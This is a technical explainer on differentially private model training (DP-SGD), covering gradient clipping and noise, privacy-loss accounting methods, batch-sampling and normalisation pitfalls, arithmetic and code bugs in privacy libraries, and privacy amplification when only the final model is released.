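The designer chooses a clipping limit C, a noise multiplier σ, a sampling rate q, a step size η and a number of steps T. At each step the software does the following:

1. It puts each of the n records into the batch independently with probability q.
2. It computes the gradient g_i of each chosen record's loss at the current parameters w.
3. It replaces each g_i with g_i / max(1, ‖g_i‖/C), which shrinks longer gradients to length C and leaves shorter ones alone.
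4. It adds up the clipped gradients.
5. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
6. It divides the result by the expected batch size qn and moves w by −η times that.

Adding or removing Alice's record changes the sum in step 4 by at most C, because her clipped gradient has norm at most C. Replacing her record changes it by at most 2C. These bounds hold for any weights, whether or not the loss is convex or smooth. Step 6 divides by the expected batch size because the actual size depends on whether Alice is in the batch.

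Alice's record also changes everyone else's gradients at later steps. This indirect effect is why the sensitivity of the whole run was so hard to bound. The privacy analysis of DP-SGD handles it by assuming that an attacker sees every noisy model produced during training. Given the parameters w at the start of a step, everyone else's gradients are the same with or without Alice's record, so only her own gradient differs. Her record influenced w only through earlier noisy steps, which the composition rules already cover.

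In the example with two low points, one record could move the best w by 2. Take C = 2, which clips no gradient between w = −1 and w = 1, and σ = 4, which gives the noise on the sum a standard deviation of 8. Training starts at w = 0, the top of the hump, and uses all 1,001 records. If one side has a majority of only one record, the gradients pull w towards that side with a total strength of 0.1, so the direction w moves depends almost entirely on the noise. With 900 records of +1 and 101 of −1, the pull is 79.9 and w almost certainly moves towards the majority's side.

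Noisy gradient descent is older than clipping. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization: Efficient Algorithms and Tight Error Bounds* (Bassily, Smith and Thakurta, 2014) credits Williams and McSherry with the first study of it. In 2013 Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate applied a stochastic version to linear classifiers. Ponomareva and colleagues explain that this method didn't need clipping because the gradients of such a model have a known maximum length.

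Bassily and colleagues also assumed a known limit on the gradients. They used one random record per step and showed that keeping the choice of record secret reduces the privacy loss enough to allow n² steps. For convex losses, the extra training loss is then of the order of √d/(εn), ignoring logarithms, and no private method can guarantee much better. Unlike objective perturbation, the method works for losses with kinks. But for the 45,220 census records, n² is about 2 billion steps.

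Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, applied the method to neural networks. They clipped each record's gradient rather than use output perturbation, because worst-case noise would ruin the model. They also found a much tighter way to add up the privacy losses.

### Adding up the privacy losses

The privacy loss of a step is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of the step's result with Alice's record to its probability without it. The loss is random because the noise is. Advanced composition uses only the ε and δ of each step, so it must allow for the worst losses those two numbers permit. Abadi and colleagues instead used the fact that the noise is Gaussian.

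Their method, the moments accountant, calculates the average of e^(λ × loss) at each step, for the worst pair of neighbouring datasets. The logarithms of these averages add up over the steps. When q is small, the logarithm for one step is close to ½λ(λ+1)q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1), which leads to

ε ≈ [T · ½λ(λ+1)q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1) + ln(1/δ)] / λ.

Any positive λ gives a valid guarantee, so the designer picks the one with the smallest ε.

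In Abadi and colleagues' example, q = 1%, σ = 4, δ = 10^-5 and T = 10,000 steps, or 100 passes over the data. Then q²T = 1, the first term is 0.0322λ(λ+1), and ln(1/δ) is 11.5. As λ increases, ε falls from 2.50 at λ = 5 to 1.51 at λ = 10 and 1.25 at λ = 19, then rises to 1.42 at λ = 32. The exact calculation gives 1.26 at the best λ, while advanced composition gives 9.34. After 40,000 steps, the exact calculation gives 2.55 and advanced composition gives 24.22.

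Much of this saving depends on keeping the batches secret. Alice's record enters about 100 of the 10,000 batches, and ε would be about 13 against an attacker who knew which ones. The calculation also requires the random draw in step 1, but many training programs shuffle the data instead.

Rényi differential privacy, which Ilya Mironov introduced in 2017, turned the moments accountant into a general definition. It bounds the Rényi divergence, a measure of distance between the two output distributions, at a chosen order α, which corresponds to λ + 1. The bounds for the steps add up, and a formula converts the total into ε and δ. Later researchers improved the formula. For the run above, the version used in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?* (Bok, 2026) gives an ε of about 1.04 instead of 1.26, with no change to the training.

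Some information is still lost, because one average can't describe a whole distribution. *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy* (Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz, 2021) computes the distribution itself. It puts the possible privacy losses of one step on a fine grid, then uses the fast Fourier transform to find the distribution of their sum over all T steps, in time proportional to about √T. This gives upper and lower limits on ε that nearly coincide. In the paper's DP-SGD example, the Rényi method clearly overstated ε. A shortcut that uses the central limit theorem to treat the whole run as a single release with Gaussian noise understated ε, which is more dangerous because people get less privacy than they were promised.

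| Accounting method | ε for the same run |
|---|---|
| Advanced composition | 9.34 |
| Moments accountant | 1.26 |
| Rényi, with the newer conversion | about 1.04 |
| Central-limit shortcut | about 0.94, possibly too low |

Better accounting is useful because ε grows roughly with √T, where T is the number of training steps. Gopi and colleagues point out that if better accounting reduces ε from 2 to 1, it can allow four times as many passes over the data.

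Methods that track the whole distribution are often called lossless, but Bok found that they don't always give the smallest ε, contrary to what researchers assumed until recently. The exception occurs when every batch has a fixed size and neighbouring datasets differ by replacing a record. A lossless method needs one pair of distributions that is at least as bad as any real case at every value of ε. For these batches no single case is the worst at every ε, so the method combines two cases into a pair that is worse than either. A Rényi method needs the worst case at only one order α, so it can use a single case.

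With σ = 4 and q²T = 1 as before, Bok's formulas for very long runs give an ε of about 2.6 for lossless accounting and 2.4 for the new Rényi bound. Both figures are about twice those in the table, mainly because replacing a record can change the sum by 2C instead of C. The Rényi bound's advantage appears as the number of steps grows, and lossless accounting still gives a smaller ε for some settings.

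### Why the noise hurts large models

As with output perturbation, the noise vector gets longer as the number of parameters d grows. *Almost Sure Convergence Analysis of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Methods* (Mukherjee and Liu, 2025) gives an upper bound of C² + dσ²C² on the average squared length of a single clipped gradient plus its noise. With a million parameters, C = 1 and σ = 1, the noise vector is about 1,000 long. The sum of a batch of 1,000 clipped gradients is that long only if they all point the same way. If they pointed in random directions, the sum would be about 32 long. For a model with a billion parameters, such as VaultGemma, the noise at the same settings would be about 31,600 long.

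These lengths overstate the harm to training, because the noise is spread evenly over all directions and has a standard deviation of only 1 along the true gradient. The harm comes from the other 999,999 directions, where random movement raises the loss wherever the loss curves upwards.

For a β-smooth cost, and ignoring the randomness of the batch, one step of size η lowers the cost on average by at least

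η‖g‖² − (βη²/2)(‖g‖² + dσ²C²/B²),

where g is the average clipped gradient, which here we take to equal the true gradient, and B is the batch size. In the example, dσ²C²/B² is 1. If the records partly disagree and g has length 0.1, ‖g‖² is only 0.01. The best step size is then about 100 times smaller than it would be without noise, and the guaranteed progress per step is also about 100 times smaller. The privacy budget limits the number of steps, so the model can't make up for this by training for longer.

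Abadi and colleagues proved that σ must grow in proportion to q√(T ln(1/δ))/ε. The noise in the average gradient has a standard deviation of σC/(qn), so q cancels, which leaves about C√(T ln(1/δ))/(nε). At a fixed ε and number of steps, a larger batch therefore does not reduce the noise, but more data, fewer steps or a weaker guarantee does. However, the theorem covers only ε below a fixed multiple of q²T. When σ is small, the factor e^(1/σ²) − 1 grows very quickly, and larger batches do help. In Abadi and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, accuracy depended quite strongly on the batch size, and the best size was roughly √n.

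They also found that adding more units to the network didn't reduce its accuracy, although it lengthened the noise vector. One explanation is that the formula above assumes the loss curves equally sharply in every direction. If the loss is almost flat in most directions, noise there raises it very little.

### What clipping does to the gradient

Clipping also changes where training ends up, even without noise. Suppose 90 people have the value 0, 10 people have the value 10, and the model is a single number w that should settle at the average, which is 1. With the loss ½(w − x)², each person's gradient is w − x. If C = 1, clipping reduces the size of the ten high-value people's gradients from almost 10 to 1. The gradients then sum to zero when 90w = 10, so w settles at about 0.11. More data of the same kind doesn't fix the error, because clipping still reduces the influence of the people furthest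 from the current model.

The same thing happens in logistic regression when the model is already right. Suppose the true probability of "yes" for some input is 90%. Each person who answers yes pulls the prediction up with strength 0.1, and each of the 10% who answer no pulls it down with strength 0.9. Averaged over everyone, the pull is 0.09 in each direction, so the two cancel. If clipping cuts 0.9 to 0.3, the average downward pull falls to 0.03 and the prediction drifts above 90%.

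*Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Online Local Private Learning with SGD* (2025) shows this error in simulations of three-parameter logistic regression, and recommends Mallows weights instead. These multiply each gradient by a factor that depends on the input but not the label. In the example, both pulls shrink by the same proportion and still cancel. The method works when each gradient is the input times a bounded number, as in a linear classifier, but it doesn't carry over to the inner layers of a neural network.

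Ponomareva and colleagues note that DP-SGD may diverge when the loss is non-convex. Researchers can prove that it approaches a point where the gradient is zero if they assume something about the gradients, for example that they are spread symmetrically around their average. Ponomareva and colleagues cite an experiment that found nearly symmetric gradients in image networks trained on standard datasets.

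Mukherjee and Liu assume that when every gradient is rescaled to length 1, the average still points broadly the same way as the true gradient. This fails in the example with the values 0 and 10. At w = 0.11 the true gradient would raise w, but the rescaled average would lower it because nine of every ten people's gradients push it down. Where the condition holds, they prove that the smallest gradient reached during training shrinks towards zero with probability 1, if the steps get smaller at a suitable rate. The theorem applies to a run that never stops, and at a fixed noise level composition gives no finite bound on the ε of such a run.

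Choosing C involves the same compromise as capping incomes before averaging them. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients during training. That median is calculated from private data, so a strict guarantee has to count the privacy loss from calculating it, or use a median from public data instead. They also clipped each layer of the network separately. With m layers clipped at C, one record can change the whole gradient by up to √m·C, and the privacy accounting must use that bound.

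Published noise levels are not always comparable, because papers define σ differently. Ponomareva and colleagues warn that some papers give the standard deviation of the noise itself instead of dividing it by C. Putting that number into a privacy calculator gives the wrong ε unless C is 1.

### One gradient for every record

Clipping needs each record's gradient, but ordinary training software calculates only the total for a batch. For a million parameters and a batch of 1,000 records, storing all the individual gradients takes about 4 gigabytes, compared with 4 megabytes for the total. Some software handles the records one at a time, which wastes the parallel hardware that makes training fast. Ponomareva and colleagues call calculating the individual gradients the slowest part of DP-SGD.

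Some techniques partly solve this problem. Software can process a large batch in small groups and add the noise once to the combined sum. For a fully connected layer, one record's gradient is the product of two vectors that training computes anyway, so its length takes little extra computation to find. Abadi and colleagues wrote software that used this structure but couldn't handle convolutional layers, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. They therefore took those layers from a network trained on a public dataset and trained only the remaining layers privately.

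### Limiting each step without clipping

A designer can also build a network whose gradients have a known maximum length, as Louis Béthune and colleagues did in 2023. The gradient for one layer's weights is the product of the layer's input and the error that comes back from the layers above, so it can be very long if other layers stretch either of these. ReLU units never lengthen a vector. If the weights of each layer don't either, every input to the network has length at most 1, and the slope of the loss is at most 1, then each layer's gradient has length at most 1, and the gradient of a network with m layers has length at most √m.

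The software then needs no per-record gradients. After each step it must adjust the weights so that they still don't stretch any vector. This doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because the adjustment uses only weights that are already private. But the limit has to cover the worst possible record, so the noise stays matched to √m even though real gradients usually get much shorter as the model learns. The restriction on the weights also prevents the network from reacting sharply to small differences between inputs.

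Wang and colleagues keep the noise small by controlling the step size. Their algorithm updates the previous noisy gradient estimate instead of computing the gradient afresh at each step. One record affects the new estimate mainly through the difference between its gradients at the old and new parameters. If the loss is β-smooth, that difference is at most β times the distance moved, and the algorithm shortens its steps to keep this bound below a chosen ζ. The sensitivity is then proportional to 2((1 − γ)ζ + γG), where G is the longest possible gradient and γ is the weight on fresh gradients. With G = 1, ζ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, this expression equals 0.29, compared with 2 if only fresh gradients are used. The guarantee needs true values of G and β, so it doesn't cover most neural networks.

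*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) puts the randomness in the network's predictions. Most classifiers end with a softmax layer, which turns scores into a list of probabilities that add up to 1. The Euclidean distance between two such lists is at most √2, so the sensitivity of this output is at most √2 for any network. At each training step, the method replaces the list p with a random one drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities, with parameters rp + α. A smaller r makes the random list depend less on p. The method protects only the inputs and treats the labels as public.

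They report 88.2% accuracy at ε = 4 on the CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 78.4% for the best earlier result, and 83.0% at ε = 1. But post-processing doesn't extend the protection of the predictions to the trained model, because the software computes the gradient by multiplying the randomised error by the inputs to each layer, which it calculates from the private record without adding noise. In a network with one layer, a record's gradient is the error times the input, so the update points along the private input however random the error is.

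The paper shows that, on average, the randomness keeps the direction of the gradient and changes only its length, which a larger step size can undo. This helps explain the high accuracy, but it also suggests that the weights learn a lot from the unprotected inputs. Unless a proof covers this second use of the inputs, the figures shouldn't be read as accuracy at ε = 1 or ε = 4 for a released model.

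### Noise that cancels over time

DP-SGD draws fresh noise at every step, and the model after t steps depends on the sum of all t noisy gradients. If each step's noise has a standard deviation of σC, the noise in that sum has a standard deviation of σC√t, or about 32σC after 1,023 steps.

We can reduce the noise in the running totals by adding noise to sums of gradients. We split 1,024 steps into single steps, pairs, fours, eights and so on, up to the whole run, and release one noisy sum for each block. Any running total is then the sum of at most ten blocks. If Alice's record is used in only one step, it affects 11 blocks, one of each size, so the sensitivity of all the sums together is √11·C, or about 3.3C. The noise in each running total has a standard deviation of at most σ × 3.3C × √10, or about 10.5σC, which is a third as much as before with the same privacy.

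This is the idea behind DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader), which Peter Kairouz and others published in 2021. Ponomareva and colleagues describe it equivalently as giving each gradient noise that partly cancels the noise added earlier. The guarantee doesn't need random batches, so the method suits training on people's phones, where a company can't choose at random which phones are available.

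Matrix factorisation generalises the block scheme. Let G be the table of summed clipped gradients, with one row per step, and let A be the matrix of ones and zeros that turns G into running totals AG. The designer writes A as a product PQ, adds independent noise Z to QG, and multiplies by P. The result is AG + PZ, the correct totals plus noise that is correlated between steps. The designer knows A before training starts, so a computer can search for the P and Q that give the least total noise. In 2022 Sergey Denisov and others extended this to training with momentum and changing step sizes, and proved that the guarantee holds even though each gradient depends on earlier noisy results.

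The sensitivity is now that of QG, and it depends on how often a record takes part. If the record takes part once, the sensitivity is C times the length of the longest column of Q. If it takes part more often, its contributions can overlap. Suppose Alice's record takes part in two steps of the block scheme. If these are the first and last steps, they share only the block that covers the whole run, and the sensitivity rises from 3.3C to 4.9C. If they are steps 1 and 2, they share ten blocks, and it rises to 6.5C. The noise must be large enough for the participation pattern with the highest sensitivity that the training schedule allows.

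This calculation is much easier than finding the sensitivity of a trained model, because every coefficient in Q is fixed in advance and clipping limits each gradient. But over a long run, a record can appear in a huge number of patterns. Banded matrices keep the problem manageable. Each column of Q has nonzero entries for only a limited number of consecutive steps, and the schedule leaves at least that many steps between two appearances of the same record. The record's contributions therefore never overlap, so k appearances multiply the sensitivity for one appearance by at most √k. For ten passes over the data, that factor is about 3.2, compared with 10 if the contributions overlapped fully.

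Using correlated noise loses some or all of the benefit of secret random batches, and that benefit is large when ε is small. But Ponomareva and colleagues cite experiments in which matrix factorisation beat DP-SGD in some settings, often by a wide margin. Later work with banded matrices suggested that the method could match or improve on the best earlier results both on phones and in data centres.

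## Which parts of a real training run escape the per-step bound?

The privacy proof for DP-SGD assumes that a record affects only its own gradient, that the software draws each batch independently at random, and that nobody uses the private data for anything except training. It also assumes that each person supplies one record and that the computer adds numbers exactly. Real runs often break one of these assumptions. The stated ε can then be too low, or give less protection than people expect, even when the clipping and the noise work as designed.

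### Computations that mix records

Clipping limits Alice's influence only if her record changes just one term of the gradient sum. Batch normalisation, a common layer in image networks, violates this condition. It rescales values inside the network using their mean and variance over the current batch, so Alice's record affects every other record's gradient. Clipping still keeps each gradient's length to at most C, but each can change by up to 2C. *Projection-Based Federated Learning on Compact Submanifolds with Geometry-Independent Differential Privacy* (2026) points out that replacing one record in a batch of B can therefore move the average gradient by 2C instead of 2C/B. With a batch of 1,000, noise scaled to 2C/B would be 1,000 times too small for the worst case.

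Batch normalisation also leaks information through the running averages of means and variances that the network keeps for use after training, because these averages are part of the released model. Protecting them would mean adding noise at every step, which would use up some of the same privacy budget. To avoid this, *On the effect of normalization layers on Differentially Private training* (2020) proposes adding a fixed set of public records to the network's input, both during training and afterwards. A simpler fix is to use another kind of layer. Ponomareva and colleagues explain that layer normalisation causes no problem because it rescales each record by its own values. According to *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (2023), group and instance normalisation are also safe.

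Contrastive training teaches a model to give similar representations to items that belong together, such as a photograph and its caption, and different representations to items that don't. By design, the loss for each pair therefore depends on every other pair in the batch. Li, Gong and colleagues explain in *Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution* (2026) that adding one pair to a batch of B can change each of the B existing clipped gradients by up to 2C and adds a new one of length up to C. The bound on the sensitivity of the sum is then (2B + 1)C. For 1,000 pairs that is 2,001C, about twice the maximum length of the sum itself.

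An earlier method adds up the gradients of the whole batch and clips the total. The sensitivity is then at most 2C, but the signal can't be longer than C, however large the batch. Li and colleagues instead split the batch into random groups, compare each pair only with others in its group, and clip each group's gradient separately. Each pair affects only one group, so the sensitivity is still 2C, while the gradients of 100 groups can add up to a length of 100C. Smaller groups mean that each pair is compared with fewer others, and groups of about 4 to 16 pairs worked best. Across eight datasets at ε = 1 and ε = 10, their method beat the earlier one by an average of 5.6 percentage points on image classification and 20.0 points on matching images with text.

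### Shuffled batches

The usual accounting assumes that each record enters each batch independently. Most training software instead shuffles the data and cuts it into equal batches, because random access to a large dataset is slow and hardware processes fixed-size batches more efficiently. Abadi and colleagues did the same in practice, and many later developers have shuffled their data but reported the ε for independent sampling.

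*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the difference can be large, for example in a single pass over the data in 10,000 batches with δ = 10^-6.

| Noise multiplier σ | ε with independent sampling | ε with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.99 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 |

At σ = 0.5, shuffling is hardly better than reading the records in a fixed order, which gives an ε of about 11.0.

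The leak comes from the equal batch sizes. Suppose C = 1, each batch holds 100 records, every other person's gradient is −1 and Alice's is +1. Alice's batch then totals −98, and every other batch totals −100. If a blank record with zero gradient replaces hers, her batch's total is −99. At σ = 0.5, the largest of 10,000 noise values is usually about 2, so Alice's batch often has the highest noisy total. Once an attacker finds it, the random order no longer protects her. With independent sampling, an attacker who knows where every other record went learns nothing from that about which batches contain Alice's.

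Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, checked whether the leak also appears in actual training by attacking models and measuring the attacker's success. They trained a small network on pictures of clothing with a stated ε of 1. The measured ε was at least 3.46 with batches of 100, but 0.96 with batches of 1,000, which is within the stated bound. With ordinary shuffling, the largest gap they found between measured and stated ε was a factor of four. Their attackers could insert specially chosen gradients, and the gaps often appeared only with strong attackers and small batches.

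Some programs group the records into batches and then shuffle only the order of the batches, while others shuffle only part of the data at a time. At a stated ε of 0.1, Annamalai and colleagues measured an ε of at least 1.00 for the first method and at least 0.29 for the second. They found such code in 2.6% of the public repositories for non-private training that they searched.

### Sampling methods that fit the accounting

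One fix is to draw the batches independently. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) did this for large datasets in *Scalable DP-SGD* by spreading the work over many machines. They also showed that the gap between shuffling and independent sampling persists over several passes through the data.

Balls-and-bins sampling is another repair that keeps most of the convenience of shuffling. It puts each record into one randomly chosen batch per pass, independently of the others. Every record still appears exactly once per pass, but the positions of the other records reveal nothing about Alice's. Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD*, found that models trained this way were about as accurate as models trained with shuffling and the same amount of noise, and that ε was similar to or lower than with independent sampling.

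Random allocation generalises this idea by placing each record in k randomly chosen steps out of t. At first, proven bounds on ε were typically up to 20% higher than for independent sampling, although simulations suggested no real gap. Feldman and Shenfeld (2026), in *Efficient privacy loss accounting for subsampling and random allocation*, closed the gap by computing the full distribution of the privacy loss. They found that, with Gaussian noise, random allocation is at least as good as independent sampling. Their method could take more than an hour in demanding cases. In one such case, the faster version in *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) took 0.012 seconds and lowered the proven ε from 0.985 to 0.92.

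Dong and Özgür (2026) explain in *Less Random, More Private* why it helps to put every record in the same number of batches. When there is little noise, a person's privacy loss is roughly proportional to the number of batches that contain their record. If that number averages 100 out of 10,000 batches, independent sampling puts about 2% of people in more than 120, while random allocation puts everyone in exactly 100. In the low-noise settings they tested, random allocation needed up to 9.6% less noise for the same guarantee. The benefit of better sampling is limited, though, because the lower bound on noise in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) applies to both shuffled and independent sampling, up to constant factors.

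Both independent sampling and random allocation produce batches of varying size, which causes two further problems. First, hardware often sets a maximum batch size, so the software must drop records from larger batches. If Alice's record leaves a full batch, another person's record takes its place, and the sum can change by 2C instead of C. VaultGemma's training capped its batches this way. In a 2025 analysis by Ganesh that covers this case exactly, the doubled sensitivity counts only in proportion to the chance that a batch overflows. Second, when people's phones send their gradients to a server, the server can count the messages, but the accounting assumes that batch sizes stay secret.

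*Counting on Dummies* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2026) solves both problems by adding a random number of blank records to each batch before capping it. If the server sees 1,030 messages, it can't tell how many are real. If Alice leaves, the calculation can treat an extra blank as taking her place, so the sum changes by at most C even in a full batch. In the paper's tests, ε rose by less than 1% when the average number of blanks matched the typical variation in batch size, which is about 32 for batches of 1,000.

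### Choices made by looking at the data

Developers usually train many models with different step sizes, clipping limits and batch sizes, then release the best one. The choice depends on the private data, so it can leak information even if every run is private. Suppose a run with ε = 1 produces a poor model 27% of the time with Alice's record in the data and 10% of the time without it. If a developer trains three models and releases the best one, the released model is poor only if all three are poor. That happens 2% of the time with Alice's record and 0.1% without it. The ratio has grown from 2.7 to about 20, so ε is now about 3.

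Keeping the number of runs random and secret helps. Jingcheng Liu and Kunal Talwar proved in 2019 that if the software stops with a fixed probability after each run and releases only the best model, the total privacy loss is at most 3ε, however many runs it makes on average. Their result holds for algorithms with δ = 0, and Nicolas Papernot and Thomas Steinke later extended the approach to DP-SGD. In the example, a 10% chance of stopping after each run gives an average of ten runs. The released model is poor 3.6% of the time with Alice's record and 1.1% without it, which corresponds to an ε of about 1.2. If the developer tunes with non-private runs instead, in general no finite ε bounds the privacy loss from tuning.

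Preparing the data can leak too. A common first step subtracts the average of each column and divides by its standard deviation. Alice's record then slightly changes every other person's input, and clipping doesn't limit the sum of thousands of small changes. *Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* recommends releasing a noisy mean and variance first and adding their privacy loss to that of training. A vocabulary built from private text leaks more obviously, because it may include a rare surname that appears only in Alice's emails, which noise added during training can't hide. Building the vocabulary from public text avoids the problem.

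Developers remove duplicates to make models memorise less, but this can weaken a differential privacy guarantee. Suppose the software reads the records in order and drops any that closely resemble one it has already kept. If Alice's record comes first and resembles 50 others that don't resemble each other, the software drops all 50, whereas it would keep them if her record were absent. The two training sets then differ in 51 records instead of one, and the guarantee for Alice weakens from ε to 51ε. Edoardo Debenedetti and others showed in 2023 that removing duplicates before private training can invalidate the guarantee completely. A safe rule judges each record without looking at the other private records, for example by comparing it with a public list.

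### Which unit the guarantee protects

A correct ε may still protect a smaller unit than people assume. For example, the contrastive method of Li and colleagues protects one matching pair, and they state that someone who contributes several pairs does not get the same guarantee.

If Alice supplies k records, they can all be in the same batch and change the sum by kC. Random sampling makes this unlikely, but her total privacy loss still grows quickly with k. In the earlier DP-SGD run with σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, the central-limit shortcut gave an ε of about 0.94 for one record, and it gives about 13.5 for ten records at the same δ.

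The kε rule for groups of records also multiplies δ by (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). In the earlier example of a passage in seven of VaultGemma's training sequences, that factor is about 188,000. It raises δ from 1.1 × 10^-10 to about 2 × 10^-5, far above 1/n for 13 billion sequences. An exact calculation for seven sequences could give better figures than this general rule.

To protect people instead of records, the software can add up all of Alice's gradients in a batch and clip the total once. The sensitivity is then C, however many records she has. Brendan McMahan and others trained a next-word prediction model this way in 2017. This method reduces accuracy because the noise is averaged over people instead of records. With a million emails from 10,000 people, the noise in the average gradient is 100 times larger than it would be if each email were its own unit. Capping the number of records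 per person loses less accuracy, but the guarantee for each person weakens as the cap rises. Neither method protects Alice in emails that other people write about her.

### Errors in arithmetic and code

Even a plain sum can have a higher sensitivity on a real computer than in exact arithmetic. Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues (2022) found in *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* that essentially all differential privacy libraries scaled their noise to the sensitivity of an exact sum but computed an inexact one.

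Integer overflow can let one person change a count by more than four billion instead of 1. On many systems, adding 1 to the largest unsigned 32-bit integer, 4,294,967,295, gives 0.

Computers store decimal numbers with limited precision, so they round after each addition. Machine-learning hardware often uses a 16-bit format that can store only whole numbers between 128 and 256. Casacuberta and colleagues' construction, applied to that format, uses 128 records with the value 1, then 128 that alternate between about 0.508 and −0.492. The exact sum is 129. When the computer adds the values in order, rounding makes each 0.508 raise the total by 1 and each −0.492 leave it unchanged, so the result is 192. With one fewer 1 at the start, the running total stays just below 128, where the format can store halves. The rounding errors then cancel, and the result is 127. Removing one record changes the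 computed sum by 65 instead of 1.

The order of the records can also matter. Casacuberta and colleagues describe a list of about 25 million ones and twos whose 32-bit sum is twice as large when the ones come first.

They used such datasets to attack libraries from Google, IBM and others. In one experiment with a stated ε of 0.5, they identified which of two neighbouring datasets the library had used in all but 3 of 20,000 runs. The datasets are contrived, and the danger is greatest for systems that let outsiders write queries. In DP-SGD, an attacker would need very precise control over the gradients of many records, so a large error is unlikely, but the proof doesn't rule it out. Repairs include converting decimals to integers, adding the records in random order, and letting the noise roll over as the sum does. The last repair works because 4,294,967,295 and 0 are only one step apart when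 integers roll over.

Ordinary programming mistakes can have effects just as large. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) describes a training program that clipped gradients after dividing them by the batch size, although its privacy calculation assumed that the clipping came first. The true sensitivity was therefore the stated value times the batch size. Checking the length of the batch gradient can catch this error. If the gradient is longer than the number of records times the stated sensitivity, the stated value is wrong.

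*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general test. It runs a program on one dataset and records the random numbers and the noisy results. Then it runs the program on a neighbouring dataset, but feeds it the recorded noisy results. Everything the program calculates from those results should be identical in both runs, so any difference shows that private data has bypassed the noise. The test also measures the distance between the two runs' inputs to each noise step, and reports an error if it exceeds the stated sensitivity. This check should also catch a batch normalisation layer left in by mistake.

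An audit of 12 open-source libraries, including Opacus, a widely used library for DP-SGD, found 13 privacy violations. There may be more, because checking stopped at the first bug in each program. The audit's test can only find errors that show up on the pairs of datasets someone tries, so passing it doesn't prove that a program is private.

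## Does releasing only the final model leak less than the accounting says?

Releasing only the final model does leak less for some kinds of model, but no such result can hold for every loss function. The accounting for DP-SGD adds up the privacy losses of all the steps, as if the developer published the model after each one. Most developers publish only the last model, which researchers call the hidden-state setting. To prove a lower ε in this setting, one has to show that later training hides what an earlier step revealed. That requires following one record's effect through the rest of the run, which is the same difficulty that makes a trained model's sensitivity hard to bound.

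Suppose Alice's record enters only the first step, where it shifts the sum of gradients by 1, and every step adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. Against an attacker who sees the model right after that step, ε is about 4.4 at δ = 10^-5. Training then continues for 99 more steps without her record. If the other people's gradients don't depend on the current parameters, as with a linear loss, the final model contains her shift of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 10, so ε is about 0.34. Composition still gives 4.4 because it includes the privacy loss from publishing the first model.

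Later steps can also preserve her influence. In the example with two low points, a small push at the top of the hump can decide which side the model ends on, and every later gradient then pushes it further in that direction. Whether later steps hide the early ones depends on the shape of the loss.

### Amplification by iteration

*Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (Feldman, Mironov and colleagues, 2018) gave the first general proof that hiding the intermediate models improves privacy. The proof covers a single pass over the data with one record per step. It requires the loss to be convex, L-Lipschitz and β-smooth, and the step size η to be at most 2/β. Under these conditions, a gradient step on the same record never moves two models further apart, as in the stability recursion.

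Take two runs that differ only in Alice's record. Her step moves the models at most 2ηL apart, and no later gradient step widens that gap. Every later draw of noise can therefore hide a part of it. The Rényi cost of hiding a shift under Gaussian noise grows with the square of the shift, so hiding it in k equal pieces costs k · (1/k)², or 1/k, of what it costs to hide it all at once. If k steps remain, counting Alice's own, the Rényi divergence of order α is at most

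2αL²/(s²k),

where s is the standard deviation of the noise on each gradient. The last person in the pass gets no benefit, and the first person's bound is n times smaller than the last person's. The order of the records doesn't have to be random or secret.

A designer who has some public data of the same kind can use it for the final steps. Every private record then has at least as many steps after it as there are public records. With 10,000 public records, the noise can be about 100 times smaller for the same guarantee.

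The theorem requires the intermediate models to stay secret, which rules out the usual way of training on people's phones, where the server sends each new version of the model to the phones. It also covers only one pass over the data. If Alice's record is used again in later passes, a designer who relies on this result alone has to add up the privacy losses from each pass, and the total grows without limit as the number of passes increases.

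### When the leak stops growing

For strongly convex losses, the privacy loss of the final model levels off however long training runs. Chourasia, Ye and Shokri (2021), in *Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent*, proved this for gradient descent on all the records at once. The loss must be λ-strongly convex and β-smooth, the step size must be below 1/β, and one record must have a limited effect on the sum of the gradients. Their bound after K steps is

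αS²/(λs²n²) · (1 − e^(−ληK/2)),

where S is the sensitivity of the summed gradients and the noise at each step has a standard deviation of s√(2η). Composition gives αS²ηK/(4s²n²), which keeps growing with K. At every step the changed record pushes the two runs apart, and the curvature of the loss pulls them back together. The gap between them therefore stops growing, while each step adds fresh noise over it.

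In one of their illustrations, with λ = 1 and η = 0.02, the composition bound exceeds theirs after about 160 steps and is five times as large after 1,000. They also worked out the exact leak for a simple squared loss. Their bound is within a factor of four of it at every step, so for that loss the bound can be tightened by at most a factor of four.

Ye and Shokri (2022), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)*, extended the result to small batches, either shuffled or drawn afresh at a fixed size. The loss must again be strongly convex and smooth, as it is in their main example, logistic regression with a squared penalty and capped inputs. Clipping applies only to the part of the gradient that comes from the data.

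For shuffled batches of size b, Ye and Shokri's bound is guaranteed to be tighter than composition after 1/(λη) + n/b passes. For 45,000 records in batches of 1,000, with λ = 0.01 and η = 1, that is 145 passes, so a model that trains well in 20 may gain nothing. Computing the bound can also cause numerical overflow, so Ye and Shokri used an approximation, and nobody has shown how much it affects the guarantee.

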